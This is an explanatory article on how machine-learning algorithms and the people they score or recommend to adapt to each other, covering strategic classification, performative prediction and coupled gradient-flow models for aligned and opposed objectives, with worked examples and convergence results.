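# How Algorithms and Their Users Adapt to Each Other: Shared Goals, Opposed Goals and the Effect of Speed

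## How an algorithm and its users change each other

Banks, video platforms and welfare offices run algorithms that learn from data about people and then help decide which loans, videos or payments those people get. People react by opening another account, reporting a different income or skipping a video they like. When the organisation next retrains the algorithm, it uses data that the previous version helped to produce, and users then react to the new version. Computer scientists, economists and mathematicians have studied this loop under several names. Most of them want to know whether the algorithm and its users ever stop changing in response to each other, and who is better off if they do.

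How an algorithm and its users change each other depends largely on what the users want. Someone looking for something to watch usually benefits from more accurate recommendations, while a loan applicant who would not repay benefits if the credit score wrongly predicts that they will.

### Loan applicants and late-night viewers

A bank lends to people above a certain credit score, and applicants know roughly what raises their score. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who sign up for many credit cards, which raises their score with little effort. FICO scores, which American lenders use widely, depend on similar features, such as the number of open bank accounts (*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, 2018). *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a Google search found more than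 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score", which suggests interest in the advice but doesn't show how many people follow it. Once enough applicants sign up for extra cards, the number of cards predicts repayment less accurately. The bank then refits the score, which makes a different trick effective.

A video platform's algorithm and its users can change each other even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign meant to get people off a short-video platform at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks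 after the platform stopped boosting the clips. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some viewers too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. Viewers' responses to the campaign clips revealed this interest, and the retrained algorithm kept showing them similar videos. Because users were assigned at random, the rise in use is hard to dispute. The explanation of what the recommender learned is an inference, though the platform's logs of what viewers saw afterwards support it.

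Some users act to influence what the algorithm will show them later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave 750 participants different descriptions of how its algorithm learned. Participants told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half the participants reported similar behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked for fear of getting too much of it.

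So a change in users' recorded behaviour doesn't always mean that their taste has changed. The viewers in the sleep campaign may have liked celebrities all along, and the listeners in the experiment clicked differently even though their taste stayed the same. The mathematical models use recorded behaviour because the algorithm trains on it.

### Notation and game terms

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
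|---|---|---|---|
| x | algorithm setting | the number or numbers the platform adjusts when it retrains | the score a borrower needs |
| z | user feature | what the algorithm takes in about one user and the user can change | a reported income, a viewing habit |
| ρ | population distribution | the spread of features across all adapting users at a given time | the share of applicants at each reported income |
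| ρ̃ | reference distribution | the spread the population would have if the algorithm gave it no reason to change | incomes as people would report them with nothing at stake |
| π | fixed group | users whose features do not respond to the algorithm | good borrowers who never polish their file |
| f1 | coupling loss | the cost to the algorithm of setting x for an adapting user with feature z | the expected damage from approving a bad loan |
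| α | moving cost | the weight on the penalty a population pays for departing from ρ̃ | the bother of opening and closing accounts |

*Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) includes among its applications a Colombian poverty score that local officials gamed. In the paper's model, the fixed group, π, consists of people who should be approved and who do not adapt to the algorithm. The adapting users are people who would be rejected on honest data. A lender that raises its threshold, x, to shut out padded applications also turns away some honest applicants it should approve, and this keeps x from rising indefinitely.

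In game theory, a *best response* is the choice that is best for one side while the other side's choice stays fixed. Suppose a bank announces a credit score threshold of 600 for the whole year. If an applicant with a score of 590 can gain ten points by opening a credit card, and thinks the loan is worth the effort, then opening the card is their best response.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. At equilibrium, applicants pad their files by the amount that benefits them most given the bank's threshold, and that threshold is the best one for the bank given the padded files.

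In a *leader-follower equilibrium*, or Stackelberg equilibrium, one side chooses first and anticipates the other's best response. If a bank would require a score of 600 from honest applicants but knows that everyone can easily add 20 points, it might require 620 from the start. Provided applicants have only one best response to each threshold, the bank does at least as well by choosing first as it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it could announce its Nash threshold and get the Nash outcome.

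### Strategic classification and performative prediction

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the applicant's problem as a game of two moves. First, a player named Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Then Contestant, who stands for everyone facing the rule, alters the inputs at a known cost. Acceptance counts +1 and rejection −1, so changing a rejection to an acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant makes the change only where it costs less than that. Jury wants the decision on the altered input to match the true label of the original one.

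Their opening example is school admission. The number of books in a household correlates with success at school, but books are cheap, and parents can easily buy more. Suppose that a book costs 0.1 on Contestant's scale, and that the school wants the children whose homes had at least 101 books before families learned of the rule. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school asks for 101, it admits children from every home that started with 82 or more. If it asks for 120, it admits only the children it wanted, but some families buy books they will not read.

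Hardt and colleagues found efficient learning methods that come arbitrarily close to the best possible result for costs like these, where the cost of a household's state does not depend on how the family reached it. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They doubted that keeping the rule secret would prevent gaming, because details leak and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats strategic classification as a leader-follower game, in which the algorithm moves first and the users respond at once and in full.

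The other framing grew out of an older worry about forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply to Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who showed in 1954 that a forecast can be self-consistent, meaning that it comes true even after it is published. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one such forecast exists. This one-dimensional case follows from the intermediate value theorem.

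Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 as performative prediction. In their framework, every setting x produces a distribution ρ(x), whatever the reason. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference from strategic classification is that performative prediction assumes the data respond smoothly to the algorithm, while strategic models start from what each person stands to gain. Leaving out the reasons allows the framework to include responses that nobody planned, such as those of the late-night viewers.

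A setting x is *performatively stable* if it is the best setting for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same x. A setting is *performatively optimal* if no other setting has a lower loss when each is measured after users have responded to it.

Retraining can settle at a stable point where a lender's loss is higher than it needs to be. Suppose a lender gives weight x to the number of accounts an applicant holds. On honest data the best weight is 1, and any other weight adds a loss of (x−1)²/2. Applicants also open z = x/2 needless accounts each, because a higher weight makes them more worthwhile, and each needless account adds 1 to the lender's loss. The total loss is therefore (x−1)²/2 + z. When the lender retrains, it treats z as fixed and minimises only the first term, so it chooses x = 1 every time and its loss is 0.5. If it accounted for the applicants'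 response, it would minimise (x−1)²/2 + x/2 and choose x = 0.5, for a loss of 0.375. Nothing in the data collected at x = 1 indicates that a lower weight would be better, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

In game theory, an optimal setting is the leader-follower equilibrium in which the algorithm leads. If users play a best response, a stable setting and its distribution form a Nash equilibrium.

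Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under a condition on three numbers. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves as x changes, β how much the slope of the loss in x shifts when the data shift, and ε how far the distribution moves per unit change in x. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. The guarantee fails when users react strongly (large ε) to an algorithm whose loss is rather flat (small γ), and retraining may then never reach a stable point.

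A platform that takes into account how users respond to its algorithm can also improve its results by moving users towards behaviour that suits its objective. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, where the platform fits its users as they are. For example, a recommender could lower its prediction error by making viewers more predictable.

In their basic forms, both framings largely leave out time. Contestant responds instantly, and the distribution ρ(x) depends only on the platform's current setting, not on what the platform did the month before.

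### What an average leaves out

Many earlier models of a responding population allow only its mean to shift, so they cannot distinguish between responses that change the mean by the same amount. For example, suppose 1,000 loan applicants all score 50 and the threshold is 60. If every applicant gains one point, the mean rises to 51 and nobody reaches the threshold. If 100 applicants gain ten points and the others stay at 50, the mean also rises to 51, but the lender has 100 new borrowers.

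Conger and colleagues found a case of this in a simulation. They tested a method that nudges x at random, records the population's mean after each nudge, fits a straight line from x to the mean, and sets x to the value that is best according to the line. Against a population with opposed interests, this method kept the classifier near x = 0. Plain gradient descent, which moves x downhill on the current loss, shifted the classifier to the right and did better. Part of the population had broken away from the rest, and the mean understated that part's importance. The simulated users followed the researchers' own equations, so the result shows that tracking the mean can fail but not how often it does. In another simulation, on loan data, the researchers changed how applicants influenced one another. The classifier's overall accuracy stayed about the same, but its errors were distributed differently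 across particular groups.

The alternative is to follow the whole of ρ over time. Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, give each side a cost. Leaving out a term for the influence of users on one another, the costs are

algorithm: ∫ f1(z, x) dρ(z) + ∫ f2(z, x) dπ(z) + (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖²

population: ± ∫ f1(z, x) dρ(z) + α KL(ρ | ρ̃)

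The first integral is the coupling loss averaged over the adapting users, and the f2 term is the corresponding loss for the fixed group. The term with κ penalises the algorithm for moving away from an initial setting x₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ ρ log(ρ/ρ̃), which is zero when the population matches its reference distribution ρ̃ and grows as users concentrate where that distribution places few of them.

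The sign in front of the population's first term determines whether the users' interests conflict with the algorithm's. If the sign is plus, the users' changes lower the same coupling loss that the algorithm lowers, and the two sides have *aligned objectives*. If it is minus, the users gain by raising that loss, and the objectives are *opposed*, or "competitive" in the papers. Recommenders are the standard example of aligned objectives, and credit scores are the standard example of opposed ones.

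### Two numbers and a speed ratio

A stripped-down version of the model, with one number for each side, is small enough to work by hand:

algorithm: (x − z)²/2 + x²/2

aligned population: (x − z)²/2 + α(z − 1)²/2

opposed population: −(x − z)²/2 + α(z − 1)²/2

The coupling loss, (x − z)²/2, measures the mismatch between the algorithm's setting x and the adapting users' position z. The term x²/2 represents the pull of a fixed group at 0. Left alone, the adapting users would be at 1, and α sets the penalty for moving away from that point.

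In an example of the aligned case, videos lie on a scale from news at 0 to celebrities at 1. The recommender aims its feed at x and the viewers watch at z. Both do worse when x and z differ, but the recommender also has news readers to serve, and the viewers have their own taste. In an example of the opposed case, x is the style of message that a spam filter targets and z is the style in which spammers write. The filter must also keep catching old spam, which stays at 0. Spammers want z to be far from x, but their messages sell worse the further z gets from their natural style at 1.

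With x = 0 and α = 2, the costs at three positions of the users are:

| z | Algorithm | Aligned population | Opposed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.375 | −0.875 |

If users start at z = 1 and the algorithm starts at 0, aligned users gain by moving towards the algorithm, to 0.5, and opposed users gain by moving away from it, to 1.5. In both cases, the algorithm will also move.

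The squared penalty can be derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the adapting users form a bell curve with variance 1 around z, and the reference distribution is the same curve around 1, the divergence is exactly (z − 1)²/2. The two numbers therefore describe a population that moves without changing shape, so they cannot represent one that splits into groups.

What remains is the pace. Let each side move downhill on its own cost, and let the *speed ratio* s say how fast the algorithm does so relative to the users:

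dz/dt = −(slope of the population's cost in z)

dx/dt = −s × (slope of the algorithm's cost in x)

At s = 1, the algorithm and the population react equally fast to a slope of the same size. In the *fast-algorithm regime*, s grows without limit and the algorithm reaches its best response before the population has moved noticeably. In the *fast-population regime*, s shrinks to zero and the population reaches its best response before the algorithm has moved.

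Zrnic and colleagues measure relative speed by τ, the number of times the faster side updates after each update by the slower side. In their spam example, the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, so τ is about 84. Conger and colleagues expect advertising algorithms to outpace their users as well, while government rules usually change more slowly than the people subject to them. In their loan simulation, the applicants took 500 steps for each step of the classifier.

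The ratio s does not appear in any of the three costs, so the Nash equilibria are the same at every speed. But the two sides may not reach an equilibrium, because users who expect the algorithm to adapt quickly may plan for its reaction and so take over the leader's role.

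## The case that platform and users share one cost

When a recommender misjudges its viewers, they have to scroll past videos they don't want, and the platform loses viewing time. Users therefore have a reason to make their tastes clear, and many do. Listeners in the music-player experiment pressed the like and dislike buttons far more often when they believed that the algorithm learned from them. Whatever either side does to reduce the mismatch for its own benefit also helps the other.

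Because the platform and its users have aligned objectives, Conger and colleagues can describe the whole system with a single quantity that falls when either side adapts. Finding where that quantity is lowest is then enough to show where the platform and its users end up.

### One energy for two sides

The quantity is called an energy, a word borrowed from physics, and it has five terms:

G(ρ, x) = ∫ f1(z, x) dρ(z) + ∫ f2(z, x) dπ(z) + α KL(ρ | ρ̃) + ½ ∬ W(z − z′) dρ(z) dρ(z′) + (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖²

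The energy adds the two sides' costs together, counting the coupling loss only once, and also includes the influence of users on one another. The coupling loss is the only term that contains both ρ and x. (The 2023 paper writes β instead of κ.)

To see how the moving cost grows, suppose half the viewers would watch news and half would watch celebrities without any influence from the feed. If the split becomes 80 to 20, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. At 95 to 5 it is about 0.49. It becomes infinite if any share of users takes up a habit that has zero probability in the reference distribution. The divergence depends only on the overall split, so two viewers who swap habits don't change it.

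The term for users' influence on one another includes W, the cost of the distance between two users. Users draw together if W grows with distance and push apart if it shrinks.

The platform and the viewers can treat this sum as a shared cost even though the platform's own cost leaves out the viewers' moving cost and the fixed group doesn't affect the viewers' cost. Each of these private terms depends on only one side's choice. When the platform compares two settings, the viewers' private terms are the same under both, so the setting that lowers G most also lowers the platform's own cost most. The same holds for the viewers. Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game, and Conger and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that their cooperative setting includes such games.

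### How a distribution moves downhill

To move a number downhill, one only needs the slope at its current value. For a distribution, one first has to say how far apart two distributions are. Conger and colleagues use the *Wasserstein-2 distance*. It considers every way of pairing the users of one distribution with places in the other, and takes the pairing with the smallest average squared distance:

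W₂(ρ, ρ′)² = the minimum, over all pairings, of the average of ‖z − z′‖²

For example, suppose two viewers are at positions 0 and 1, and the target positions are 1 and 2. If each viewer moves by one, the average squared distance is 1. If the viewer at 0 moves to 2 and the other stays put, the average is 2. The first pairing gives the smaller average, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is 1. This measure suits a population whose habits change gradually, because users have to pass through the positions in between. Under some other measures, steepest descent would delete viewers in one place and create them in another.

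The slope comes from the *first variation* of G, which is the change in G per unit of population added at z, when the same amount disappears elsewhere. Up to a constant, it is

δG/δρ(z) = f1(z, x) + α log(ρ(z)/ρ̃(z)) + ∫ W(z − z′) dρ(z′)

One can think of this as the height of the ground at z. Users move in the direction in which the ground falls fastest, at a speed equal to its slope, and the population changes according to

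∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ ∇ δG/δρ)

The operator div accounts for arrivals and departures, so the share of users at z rises when more arrive than leave. The logarithm raises the landscape wherever users are more crowded than in the reference distribution, so the landscape changes as they move. At the minimum of G, the landscape is level wherever there are users, and this condition determines the shape of the final population.

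The 2024 paper also describes how single users move. For each user, the moving cost becomes a pull towards the common positions in ρ̃ and a random jitter, both of which grow with α. If nothing else acted on the users, the pull and the jitter would together reproduce ρ̃. A large α therefore keeps the population as a whole at its usual spread, but individual users can still move.

The algorithm's setting x is just a number, or a list of numbers, and follows ordinary gradient descent, dx/dt = −∇ₓG. To combine the two motions, Conger and colleagues replace x with a distribution μ whose whole mass sits at the point x. The Wasserstein-2 distance between a point mass at x and one at x′ is the ordinary distance ‖x − x′‖. The algorithm has no jitter, so a point mass remains a point mass, and steepest descent for μ is exactly gradient descent for x. The pair γ = (ρ, μ) then lives in one space, where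 squared distance is W₂(ρ, ρ′)² + ‖x − x′‖², and follows one equation:

∂γ/∂t = div(γ ∇ δG/δγ)

This is a gradient flow of the whole system, so G falls at a rate equal to the users' average squared speed plus the algorithm's squared speed. It keeps falling until both the users and the algorithm stop moving.

### Convergence to one steady state

A landscape can have several valleys. Conger and colleagues proved that this one has a single lowest point, and that the system approaches it exponentially fast, if the terms of G curve upwards strongly enough. The guaranteed rate is

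λ = λ1 + min(λ2 + κ, αλ̃)

Here λ1 is the smallest curvature of the coupling loss when z and x can both vary, and λ2 is the smallest curvature of the fixed group's loss in x. The constant λ̃ measures how sharply the logarithm of the reference distribution bends downwards. For a bell curve it is one divided by the variance, so a population with narrow habits has a large λ̃. The theorem requires that λ1 and λ2 are not negative, that W is convex and that λ is above zero. Then

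G(t) − G_min ≤ e^(−2λt) × (G(0) − G_min)

and the distance to the steady state shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, for instance, the excess energy halves at least every 3.5 units of time. Because of the minimum in the formula, the side with the weaker restraint sets the guaranteed pace. Making it costlier for users to move doesn't improve the guarantee if λ2 + κ is already the smaller number.

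This guarantee can come entirely from each side's reluctance to change, rather than from agreement between them. This is the case for the logarithmic loss that the researchers use in their simulations, where λ1 and λ2 are both zero and λ is the smaller of κ and αλ̃. The squared mismatch (x − z)²/2 has the same weakness, because it is zero wherever x equals z. With this mismatch as their only cost, a feed and its viewers could settle at any point where they match.

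The proof first shows that the energy G has a minimum. It starts with a sequence of states whose energies approach the lowest possible value. The penalties on both sides keep the users and x from drifting off to infinity, so a subsequence converges to a limit. G cannot be higher at the limit than the value the sequence approaches, so the limit is a minimum.

The next step concerns curvature. Take any two states, pair up their users in the cheapest way, and move everyone in a straight line to their partner's position while x moves in a straight line too. Let d be the distance between the states, made up of a part d_ρ for the users and a part d_x for the algorithm, with d² = d_ρ² + d_x². Along this path, the second derivative of G is at least

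λ1 d² + (λ2 + κ) d_x² + αλ̃ d_ρ²

This is never less than λd², which explains the minimum in the rate. This property, called *displacement convexity*, means that G cannot have two lowest points, because it would have to be even lower somewhere between them.

Curvature also limits how flat the ground can be far from the minimum. Let D be the average squared slope for the users plus the squared slope for the algorithm. Expanding G along the path from the current state to the minimum gives

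G − G_min ≤ d√D − (λ/2)d²

The right-hand side is at most D/(2λ) for every d, so G must be steep wherever the excess energy is large. G falls at the rate D, so the excess shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ times its current size and therefore decays exponentially. Applying the same inequality from the minimum outwards gives d² ≤ (2/λ)(G − G_min), so the distance shrinks along with the energy.

Conger and colleagues assume that the equations have sufficiently smooth solutions and leave the details to future work. The 2024 version of the theorem allows the coupling loss to curve downwards, as long as the restraints on both sides outweigh that curvature.

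### The feed and the celebrity fans

In the two-number example, with news at 0, celebrities at 1 and α = 2, the shared energy is

G = (x − z)²/2 + x²/2 + (z − 1)²

The recommender's cost is lowest when 2x = z, and the viewers' cost is lowest when 3z = x + 2. Both conditions hold only at x = 0.4 and z = 0.8. The table compares this steady state with two starting points.

| State | Mismatch | Recommender's cost | Viewers' cost | G |
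|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, z = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 1, z = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 0.4, z = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

If the feed starts with news only, both sides gain, though the news readers, whom the feed originally suited perfectly, do worse. If it starts exactly where the celebrity fans want it, the fans lose because the recommender moves away to serve the news readers. A shared coupling loss ensures that the total loss falls, but not that each side ends up better off.

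The two sides cannot oscillate around the steady state, however much faster one of them is. Write u for z − 0.8 and v for x − 0.4. With speed ratio s, the equations of motion are

du/dt = −3u + v

dv/dt = s(u − 2v)

The solutions are sums of two exponentials, whose rates r satisfy r² + (3 + 2s)r + 5s = 0. The discriminant, (3 + 2s)² − 20s, equals 4(s − 1)² + 5, which is at least 5, so the roots are real and the solutions don't oscillate. Both roots are negative, so u and v decay to zero. At s = 1 the slower exponential decays at a rate of about 1.38, somewhat faster than the rate of 1 that the theorem guarantees here.

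Either side may still reverse direction once. If the feed starts at 0 and the viewers adapt much faster, they first move from 1 to about 0.67, their best response to a news feed. They then rise back to 0.8 as the feed moves towards them. Repeated cycles are impossible for any shared energy under gradual adjustment, because G falls at every speed ratio and a cycle would have to return it to an earlier value. A platform that retrains in large jumps can overshoot the minimum, so this argument doesn't rule out cycles there.

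Speed matters more when the shared cost has several minima, a case the theorem excludes. Suppose news is now at −1 and celebrities at 1, and each side has an additional private cost, u⁴/4 − u²/2, where u is its own position. This cost is lowest at the two ends. Adding both private costs to the mismatch, (x − z)²/2, gives two equally good minima, one with both sides at −1 and one with both at 1. Let the feed start at 0.5 and the viewers at −0.5. If the feed is much faster, it jumps to about −0.79, its best response to the viewers, and both sides then settle on news. If the viewers are much faster, they jump to about 0.79 and both sides settle on celebrities. In both cases, the slower side's starting position determines which minimum the system reaches.

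### A simulation in which both sides gain

Conger and colleagues simulated aligned objectives with a classifier instead of a recommender. The users whose correct label was 0 adapted so that the classifier would label them correctly, while those whose correct label was 1 stayed fixed. The adapting users resemble viewers who dislike horror films and might skip them conspicuously so that the platform stops mistaking them for horror fans. The reference distribution was the population's starting distribution, with α = 0.1 and κ = 1, and the users also influenced one another.

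The adapting population moved away from the fixed group, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The classifier made better predictions, and the adapting users got the label they wanted more reliably. Both the population and the classifier appeared to have stopped changing by about t = 40. The influence between users did not meet the theorem's convexity requirement, so the run suggests that convergence is possible under weaker conditions. The run is weak evidence about real users, though, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to reduce the classifier's loss.

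### Whether users are better served or just easier to predict

The classifier in that simulation improved partly because people changed to suit it. This is the main objection to treating recommendation as cooperation: the shared cost can fall because of steering, even if the algorithm serves users no better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from learning with an identity. If L(x, ρ) is the loss of setting x on population ρ, then

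L(x, ρ_new) = L(x, ρ_old) + [L(x, ρ_new) − L(x, ρ_old)]

The first term on the right reflects learning, and the bracket reflects steering. When the video feed moves from 0 to 0.4 and its viewers move from 1 to 0.8, the mismatch falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If the viewers had stayed at 1, it would have fallen only to 0.18. Steering therefore accounts for 0.10 of the 0.42 improvement, or about a quarter. A platform that tracks only its current error can measure the total improvement but not how much of it came from steering.

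The recommender in this model only follows the slope of its loss on the current users, so it doesn't plan to change anyone. Real systems may have stronger reasons to steer users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system trained to do well over a long period has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. How far a firm can steer users depends on its influence over them, which *Performative Power* (2022) treats as a form of market power. In the model of *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), algorithms that aggressively recommend certain items narrow the set of items users prefer over time.

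Steering can also mislead the platform about how good its algorithm is. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on a sample of people who react to the predictions. In their worst case, the sample changes to confirm the model, so that mathematically both the model and the sample minimise the loss. Aligned objectives have the same structure, but here it causes error, because the model may do much worse on people outside the sample. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how large this error can be. One of their examples is a route-planning app tested on drivers in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. The limits there depend partly on the share of test drivers who changed their route because of the predictions. In the video example, the platform would measure a mismatch of 0.08 among its adapted viewers,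 but new celebrity fans arriving at 1 would face a mismatch of 0.18.

Defenders of the model can reply that its cost already accounts for steering. With the feed at 0.4, viewers at 1 benefit from moving to 0.8, because this lowers their cost from 0.18 to 0.12 even with the cost of the move included. The coupling loss can also measure something other than prediction error. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss can encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy, so a platform could choose one that measures dissatisfaction. And people's tastes change without any recommender, so a change in taste isn't in itself a harm. Carroll and colleagues suggest using past interaction data to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences. The designers could then compare that shift with one they consider safe, such as how preferences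 would have developed without the system.

This reply is convincing as long as the reference distribution describes what users really want, but it fails if their wants change with their habits. Suppose the celebrity fans get used to whatever they watch, so their reference point follows them and moving adds no cost. They then drift towards the feed, the feed drifts towards the news readers, and both end at 0. The mismatch and the shared cost are both zero, but the celebrity fans now watch only news. To learn that they once preferred something else, the platform would need data from before they adapted, or from similar people who never used the feed.

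## The case that platform and users want opposite things

The errors that a lender is trying to remove help loan applicants who would not repay. Conger and colleagues describe such applicants as a population that "benefits from being classified incorrectly". When the lender improves its score, these applicants lose and have a reason to change whatever the score now relies on.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, find the same conflict in computer security. Credit card thieves choose how much to charge, and at what kinds of businesses, to avoid triggering an alert. Spammers design message templates that get a low score from popular filters. Even recommenders, the standard example of aligned objectives, have some users who submit false data to get a product recommended.

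Researchers who study such cases usually assume that the adversary wants to maximise the algorithm's losses. This makes the conflict a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The assumption is useful in practice because an organisation can choose the setting whose worst outcome is least bad, and then knows the most it can lose.

### One sign change

When objectives are aligned, both sides lower the same energy, G. With opposed objectives, the coupling loss has a minus sign in the population's cost, so the two sides no longer have an energy that both of them lower. Conger and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the population's whole cost and let the users maximise it. Both sides then act on one quantity, in opposite directions:

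F(ρ, x) = ∫ f1(z, x) dρ(z) + ∫ f2(z, x) dπ(z) + (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖² − α KL(ρ | ρ̃) − ½ ∬ W(z − z′) dρ(z) dρ(z′)

The algorithm moves down the slope of F and the population moves up it:

dx/dt = −∇ₓF

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ ∇ δF/δρ)

Mathematicians call this motion *gradient descent-ascent*. When the objectives were aligned, both sides' motion lowered the energy G. Here, F changes at a rate equal to the users' average squared speed minus the algorithm's squared speed, so it rises when the users move faster and falls when the algorithm does. Because F can return to an earlier value, the argument that ruled out cycles in the aligned case fails. Conger and colleagues warn that equations of this type can produce cycles or even chaos.

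A very simple game already has a cycle. Suppose a spam filter can be lenient towards formal messages (x above 0) or chatty ones (x below 0), and spammers can write formally (z above 0) or chattily (z below 0). The coupling loss is xz, and neither side has any other cost. Then

dz/dt = x

dx/dt = −z

Spammers move towards the style that gets through, and the filter becomes stricter about the style they use. If the filter starts at x = 1 and the spammers at z = 0, the spammers become more formal until the filter has lost all its leniency towards formal messages. By then z = 1, so the filter keeps getting stricter, and the spammers start to become less formal. The sum x² + z² never changes, so the two sides circle forever around the point (0, 0), where neither would have a reason to move.

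### Changing must become costly faster than it becomes rewarding

Nothing slows the chase in that game, because changing style costs the spammers nothing. With a moving cost, they may settle down, provided the cost grows fast enough. The curvature condition is

αλ̃ > Λ1

Λ1 is the largest upward curvature of the coupling loss in z, so it limits how fast the reward for moving a little further can grow as a user moves. The left-hand side, αλ̃, is the slowest rate at which the penalty for moving a little further grows. If αλ̃ is larger than Λ1, the penalty eventually matches the reward, and users have one best response to each algorithm setting.

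In the two-number example, Λ1 and λ̃ are both 1, so the condition is α > 1. The table shows the reward and the cost of moving further, per unit of distance, when the filter is at x = 0.

| Spammers' position z | Reward | Cost if α = 2 | Cost if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 20 | 5 |

With α = 2, the spammers do best at z = 2. With α = 0.5, the reward is larger at every position beyond 1, and the spammers always gain by going further, so they have no best response.

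The condition also depends on how varied the users are to begin with. If the spammers' natural styles had a variance of 4 instead of 1, λ̃ would be 1/4 and αλ̃ only 0.5 at α = 2, so the condition would fail. The shape of the algorithm's loss matters too. In the simulations in the 2023 paper, the chance of approval rises along an S-shaped curve with steepness b, and the logarithmic loss then has a curvature of at most b²/4. With their value of b = 3, Λ1 is 2.25. A sharper cut-off makes the condition harder to meet, because a small change near the threshold makes a bigger difference to an applicant's chances. (The same condition bears on whether a population stays in one group.)

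### Convergence when both sides move

In their 2023 paper, Conger and colleagues proved convergence for opposed objectives only when either the algorithm or the population adapts much faster than the other. The faster side is then always at its best response, so they could substitute that response into F and study the slower side alone. This restored an energy that changes in only one direction over time. They expected the same equilibrium at intermediate speeds but left the proof to future work.

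Their 2024 paper supplied it. Both sides move at once, at equal speed, and the theorem requires neither to be faster. If the users' influence on one another, W, is convex and both sides start with finite speeds, then

distance(t) ≤ e^(−λt) × distance(0)

where λ is the smaller of αλ̃ − Λ1 and the smallest curvature of the algorithm's own cost in x, and must be positive. The distance is that to the steady state, measured as in the aligned case. There is only one steady state, and it is also the only Nash equilibrium.

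The proof compares two runs of the system from different starting points. Each side's own curvature draws the runs together. The coupling between the sides has no net effect on the distance between the runs. The sides have the same coupling loss with opposite signs, so whatever the coupling adds to the distance through the users' motion, it subtracts through the algorithm's. All runs therefore approach one another, and since the users' features also stay within bounds on average, the runs approach a single steady state. There, the slope of each side's loss with respect to its own variables is zero. Each side's problem has only one best answer, so each must be at its best response.

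The distance to the equilibrium always falls when the condition holds. A platform couldn't track this distance without knowing where the equilibrium is, but it could in principle track the sum of the two squared speeds, which Conger and colleagues show also decays exponentially.

Having only one equilibrium matters for prediction. Brückner and colleagues point out that if a game has several equilibria and each side follows a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

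The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. In the simulation where plain gradient descent outperformed the method that tracks the mean, αλ̃ was 1 and Λ1 was 1.483, so the theorem did not guarantee convergence, but both sides still converged. Λ1 is the worst curvature anywhere, and it matters less if few users are near where it occurs.

But some condition is necessary, even when both sides' movements are partly random. In *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) studied a game between two distributions, each with random jitter. The coupling loss is a multiple of xz, as in the formal and chatty spam. Each side also has its own loss, u⁴/12 − u²/2, where u is its position. This loss has a hump at 0 and is lowest at about −1.7 and 1.7, so it pushes both sides away from the centre. They proved that if the coupling is strong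 enough and the jitter small enough, the averages of the two distributions can circle forever, in which case the distributions never reach the game's unique equilibrium.

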